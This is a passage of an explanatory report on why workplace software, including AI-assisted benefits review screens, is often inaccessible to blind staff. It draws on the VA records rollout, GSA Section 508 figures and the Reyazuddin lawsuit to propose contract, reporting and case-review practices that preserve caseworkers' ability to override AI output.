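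The VA launched the system in White City, Oregon, in June 2022 anyway. Santos sued two years later, according to Federal News Network's *VA employee files EHR lawsuit, claiming lack of accessibility features* (2024). In the lawsuit, she claims she now has to give sighted colleagues work she used to do herself. At one point, more than 1,000 accessibility complaints were waiting for the VA to assess them or the supplier to fix them, according to KFF Health News' *Blind to Problems*. Nextgov/FCW's sources still described the system as noncompliant in February 2025. By July, the VA was preparing to resume the rollout, according to Washington Technology's *VA is overlooking accessibility requirements when procuring IT, watchdog says* (2025).

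A benefits office's contract for its review screen could make the final payment depend on a test by disabled staff. They would complete a review on the screen as the office has configured it, and the office would pay only if they could reject the AI's output and confirm that the rejection went through. The contract should also apply the same standard to every later update and set a deadline for repairs, such as five working days for a fault that prevents a decision. A small office may lack the bargaining power to get these terms from a large supplier, but it can negotiate jointly with other offices or choose a different product.

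Accessibility requirements in contracts achieve little if nobody enforces them. The US General Services Administration's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report* found that 48% of federal agencies almost always include accessibility requirements when they invite bids, but only 30% almost always check what they receive. Agencies with better purchasing practices did not have meaningfully more accessible technology among the items they tested. Agencies also complained that suppliers' conformance reports were inconsistent or unreliable.

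### How accessible government staff tools are

The same assessment includes figures on internal tools, which 60 agencies reported about themselves. Of the ten intranet pages that staff view most at each agency, 41% fully conformed to the Section 508 standards. The results for everything the agencies had tested in the past year look better, but they had tested very little of their software:

| Technology | Share tested | Share of tested items that fully conformed |
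|---|---|---|
| Intranet pages | 53% | 65% |
| Software | 5% | 47% |
| Public web pages | 37% | 72% |

Multiplying the two figures for software shows that agencies had evidence of full conformance for only about 2% of it. Most of the other 98% is untested, and a single minor fault stops an item from conforming fully, so some of it may still be accessible. But an agency that plans to add an AI score to one of these programs usually can't tell whether a blind employee could use the program.

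The most common defects on heavily viewed web pages included missing text alternatives, tables or forms whose structure is only visual, poor contrast, and controls without proper names. The same defects would hide the payslip, the arrears line and the Override button from the caseworker. Developers have known how to fix these faults for years. Only 15% of agencies tested software with disabled people before release, and 13% did so for internal web pages.

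The previous year's figure for intranet pages was 20%, according to Federal News Network's *Five takeaways from GSA's latest Section 508 assessment*. The rise to 41% may not be an improvement, because fewer agencies responded and the reporting rules changed. GSA advises against comparing the two years. In March 2026, the U.S. Access Board's *General Services Administration Publishes Annual Governmentwide Section 508 Assessment* noted that the government still falls short of its legal obligations, including those to its own employees.

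### Can an employee sue the supplier?

Suing the supplier seems the most direct route to a repair, since the supplier controls the code. Blind workers tried this with Epic, whose health record software is common in US hospitals. In 2017, Manuel Morse sued Epic and the Boston hospital where he worked, alleging that the software left him unable to do his job, according to the National Federation of the Blind (2017). The Federation then brought its own suit against Epic. Its *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2019) argued that by selling inaccessible software to hospitals, Epic was interfering with blind people's right to work free from discrimination.

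Fierce Healthcare's *Federal judge tosses out disability lawsuit against Epic* reports that the Federation wanted a court order to stop Epic from selling or installing inaccessible software in Massachusetts, but a judge dismissed the case. The case relied on what Access * Ability's *This week in accessibility* (2024) calls an extremely narrow state law, so the dismissal does not settle who must fix inaccessible software elsewhere.

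Equal Entry's *Why This Electronic Health Records Accessibility Lawsuit Matters* describes a case about a blind employee, also decided in Epic's favour. The product reportedly became accessible in 2018 and inaccessible again in 2019. If so, a successful repair may last only until the next release, so the benefits office has good reason to cover updates in its contract.

### An accessible product that the buyer made inaccessible

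The supplier is not always to blame for an inaccessible tool. In 2009, Montgomery County in Maryland moved its customer service staff into a single call centre that used Oracle's Siebel software. The appeal judge Diaz (2015) explains in *Reyazuddin v. Montgomery County, Maryland* that the software had two modes. One relied on a Microsoft technology that screen readers could not interpret, while the other used ordinary web code, which they could. The county's licence covered both modes, and different staff could have used different modes at the same time.

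The county put everyone on the inaccessible mode, arguing that extra features such as a toolbar linked to the phones made staff more productive. It first asked Oracle about accessibility in November 2009, the month the first of Yasmin Reyazuddin's colleagues moved to the centre. The county did not transfer Reyazuddin, who is blind and had worked with them answering residents' questions about health services and benefit applications. She kept her salary, but she estimated that her new tasks filled at most four or five hours a day.

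A conformance report on the accessible mode could have been accurate and still useless to Reyazuddin. A review screen can likewise become inaccessible if the benefits office switches off the text version of the explanation chart to save space, or adds its own menu of reason codes that doesn't work from the keyboard. The office therefore has to test its own configuration, even if the supplier has already tested the product.

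Reyazuddin's expert estimated that an accessible solution would cost at least $129,600, while the county's expert put the cheapest option at $648,000. The county had already spent about $11.4 million on the centre. A lower court decided the cost was too high, partly because the county had set aside only $15,000 a year for accommodations. The appeal court rejected that reasoning because it would let an employer avoid its duty by budgeting nothing. It sent the case to trial.

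In 2016 a jury found that the county had failed to accommodate Reyazuddin and that making the centre accessible would not have been an undue hardship. It awarded her no damages. Diaz (2021) recounts in *Reyazuddin v. Montgomery County, Maryland* that the county transferred her only after the verdict, nearly seven years after it transferred the first of her colleagues.

### What the accommodation repaired

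In *Reyazuddin v. Montgomery County, Maryland*, the trial judge Chasanow (2017) describes how software was adapted for Reyazuddin, who used a screen reader. The county first asked her to enter callers' requests through the public's online form, but its CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated programs, often blocked her. County staff then built her a private version without the CAPTCHA. In a demonstration, this version took fewer steps than the main system. A contractor also adapted a health department database to work with her screen reader.

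She still could not use the main internal system or the interactive maps, so she took a narrower range of calls than her colleagues. To correct a record after a call, she had to ask a supervisor. Her expert estimated that fixing the main system would cost about $63,000 and take three to five weeks, though the system might still freeze occasionally. The county expected an upgrade to solve the problem.

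Chasanow ruled that the county had provided a reasonable accommodation because Reyazuddin now had full-time, meaningful work with the same pay and promotion prospects as her colleagues. The law let the county choose among effective accommodations, so it did not have to give her every tool her colleagues used. Reasonable accommodation is a sensible test of whether a job is fair, but it is too weak for human oversight. A caseworker who has to ask a supervisor to correct a mistaken Accept cannot reverse the AI's output independently, even if the arrangement is lawful.

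The county eventually had to pay $837,923.49 for Reyazuddin's legal fees, expenses and costs (Chasanow, 2022, *Reyazuddin v. Montgomery County, Maryland*). That is more than the county's expert estimated the repair would cost, and it doesn't include the county's own legal work. By then the call centre had other blind employees and a technology manager whose regular duties included accessibility.

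### Reporting a barrier without being penalised for it

Reyazuddin and Santos both raised the problem before their employers launched the new software, so they needed someone with the authority to delay it. A better complaint form would probably not have helped either of them. The benefits office should give one named person the power to postpone a release or restore the previous version, and should not judge that person by how many claims the team clears.

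A report of an accessibility fault should describe the tool, not the employee's medical history. "NVDA announces the Override button only as 'button'" is enough for a developer to start work. The caseworker should be able to set the claim aside without deciding it, and should get a reference number and a date for the repair. If the reporting form is part of the faulty software, the office also needs to accept reports by email or phone.

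Lost time alone can penalize caseworkers for reporting a fault. A caseworker who needs 9 minutes per claim and spends 18 minutes describing a fault completes two fewer claims that day. The office should count the reporting time as work and remove the claims the fault blocked from the quota, or caseworkers will learn not to report faults.

Managers can also mistake a fault in the software for poor performance. Reyazuddin's supervisors put her on an improvement plan, partly because they thought she gave callers inaccurate information and managed her calls inefficiently. The two sides disagreed about the causes. Her tools slowed her down in at least one way, because she had to ask callers for their name and postcode, which her colleagues' screens showed automatically.

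Deadlines seem to help. About 70% of the agencies in GSA's assessment had no required timetable for repairs, but among those that had one, 80% to 90% reported meeting it. Agencies that set deadlines may simply be better organised, which could explain part of this result, but setting a deadline takes little effort.

### Linking each fault to a requirement

A complaint such as "the screen doesn't work for me" can pass between departments for months. The software design by Jerry and colleagues suggests a way to make responsibility clearer. In their example, a language model writes medication instructions for patients, including people with low vision or cognitive disabilities. Automated checks then test how readable the text is, how closely its meaning matches the source, and whether its facts agree with the source.

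A person has to review the text before release if a score crosses a set threshold, the text contains a safety-critical passage, or the system is very uncertain. For example, the software escalates instructions that give a different dose from the patient's medication record. The reviewer may be a clinician, an accessibility specialist or a patient, depending on the problem. The software logs what triggered the review, which part of the text was affected, an identifier for the requirement at stake, and what the reviewer decided and why. Supervisors look for patterns in the log, such as repeated corrections under one requirement, and change the rules or thresholds.

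Jerry and colleagues have built this system but have not tested it with users, so nobody knows whether it catches the right problems or whether disabled reviewers can use it. Its reviewers also check AI-written text for patients rather than decide cases about people. The log is the part most worth copying. An entry for the benefits claim might read: "Letter has no text. WCAG 1.1.1. Owner: post room. Decision postponed. Repair due 14 May." The office can use the entry to see who owns the fault and, later, to find every other claim with the same fault.

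*A Human-in/on-the-Loop Framework for Accessible Text Generation* (2026) sends doubtful texts to an expert with a checklist and accepts those that satisfy at least two-thirds of the checklist's dimensions. That threshold would be dangerous for a review screen, because a screen could pass with clear language and good contrast but no usable way to reject the AI's output. The office should require every step needed for a decision to be accessible.

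### Giving the review to someone else

The common response to an inaccessible screen is to give the claim to a sighted colleague. This helps the claimant, who needs the May payment now and would otherwise wait three weeks for a software update. US law also lists reassigning an employee to a vacant post among the possible accommodations.

This arrangement works poorly if it becomes permanent. The disabled caseworker loses practice at reviewing claims, and perhaps the chance of a promotion that depends on it. Reyazuddin spent years on improvised tasks, which shows how a temporary arrangement can drag on. The software's fault also becomes harder to notice because the people it affects no longer use the screen. The office may record fewer errors, wrongly conclude that the software has improved, and not discover the mistake until it hires another blind caseworker.

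Temporarily reassigning a claim is defensible when the claim is urgent, the caseworker cannot review it properly, and the office has already ordered the repair. The reassignment should cover only the affected claims, leave the caseworker's pay and grade unchanged, and end on a set date. If the repair is late, someone senior should have to approve any extension and explain it to the caseworker. Two-thirds of the agencies in GSA's assessment did not create or maintain the required plans for giving people access by other means when technology is not accessible, so many would have to improvise.

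Having someone read documents aloud to the caseworker is often better than reassigning the claim, because the caseworker still makes the decision. This works well for handwritten letters that OCR cannot convert, and it may be a reasonable permanent arrangement if such letters are rare. If a tenth of the caseworker's 46 daily claims contained one, and each took three minutes to read, the reader would spend about 14 minutes a day. If every claim needed four minutes of reading, it would take about three hours a day, and converting the documents would probably be cheaper.

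Having a helper operate the tool for the caseworker is much harder to defend. KFF Health News reports that at least one VA employee in Oregon was offered a helper to read the screen and click for them. A caseworker who tells a helper to "override it" has to trust that the helper pressed the right button. This may be better than leaving a claimant unpaid for a day or two. After that, the office should restore an older version that works, switch to an accessible mode, or stop using the AI's recommendations until the supplier has fixed the control.

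### Decisions already made on the faulty screen

Fixing the review tool does not help the claimants whose letters the caseworker could not read. The court rulings dealt only with the employee's job, so what follows is a proposal.

The office first has to establish when the fault began, which may be the date of an update rather than of the first complaint. It can then find the affected claims by searching for those that match the faulty version, the way the caseworker used it, and the kind of evidence it hid. Suppose the fault lasted 60 working days and the caseworker decided 46 claims a day, a tenth of which included a scanned letter. That makes 276 claims. If half of those ended in a held payment, the office has 138 to check first, which would take 11.5 hours at five minutes each.

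The office should first recheck claims where it withheld money, because delay hurts those people most. The new reviewer should read the letter before seeing the AI's score or the earlier decision. If many of the 138 decisions are wrong, the office should recheck the released payments too and look for similar faults elsewhere. If none is wrong, it can check a sample of the rest. It should also recheck some claims decided by sighted colleagues, who may have missed the same letters through haste. Otherwise, the disabled caseworker will look like the only source of error.

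Claimants should not have to appeal to benefit from this. The office should pay what it owes, explain that it had not properly considered their evidence, and reopen any appeal deadline that has passed. It should be much more reluctant to demand money back where the error favoured the claimant, who may have sent the right documents and spent the payment in good faith.

The provider also needs to know. If it retrains the AI on reviewers' decisions, each mistaken Accept may have trained the system to treat late wages as a sign of error. The office should ask the provider to remove or correct those records before the next version goes into use.
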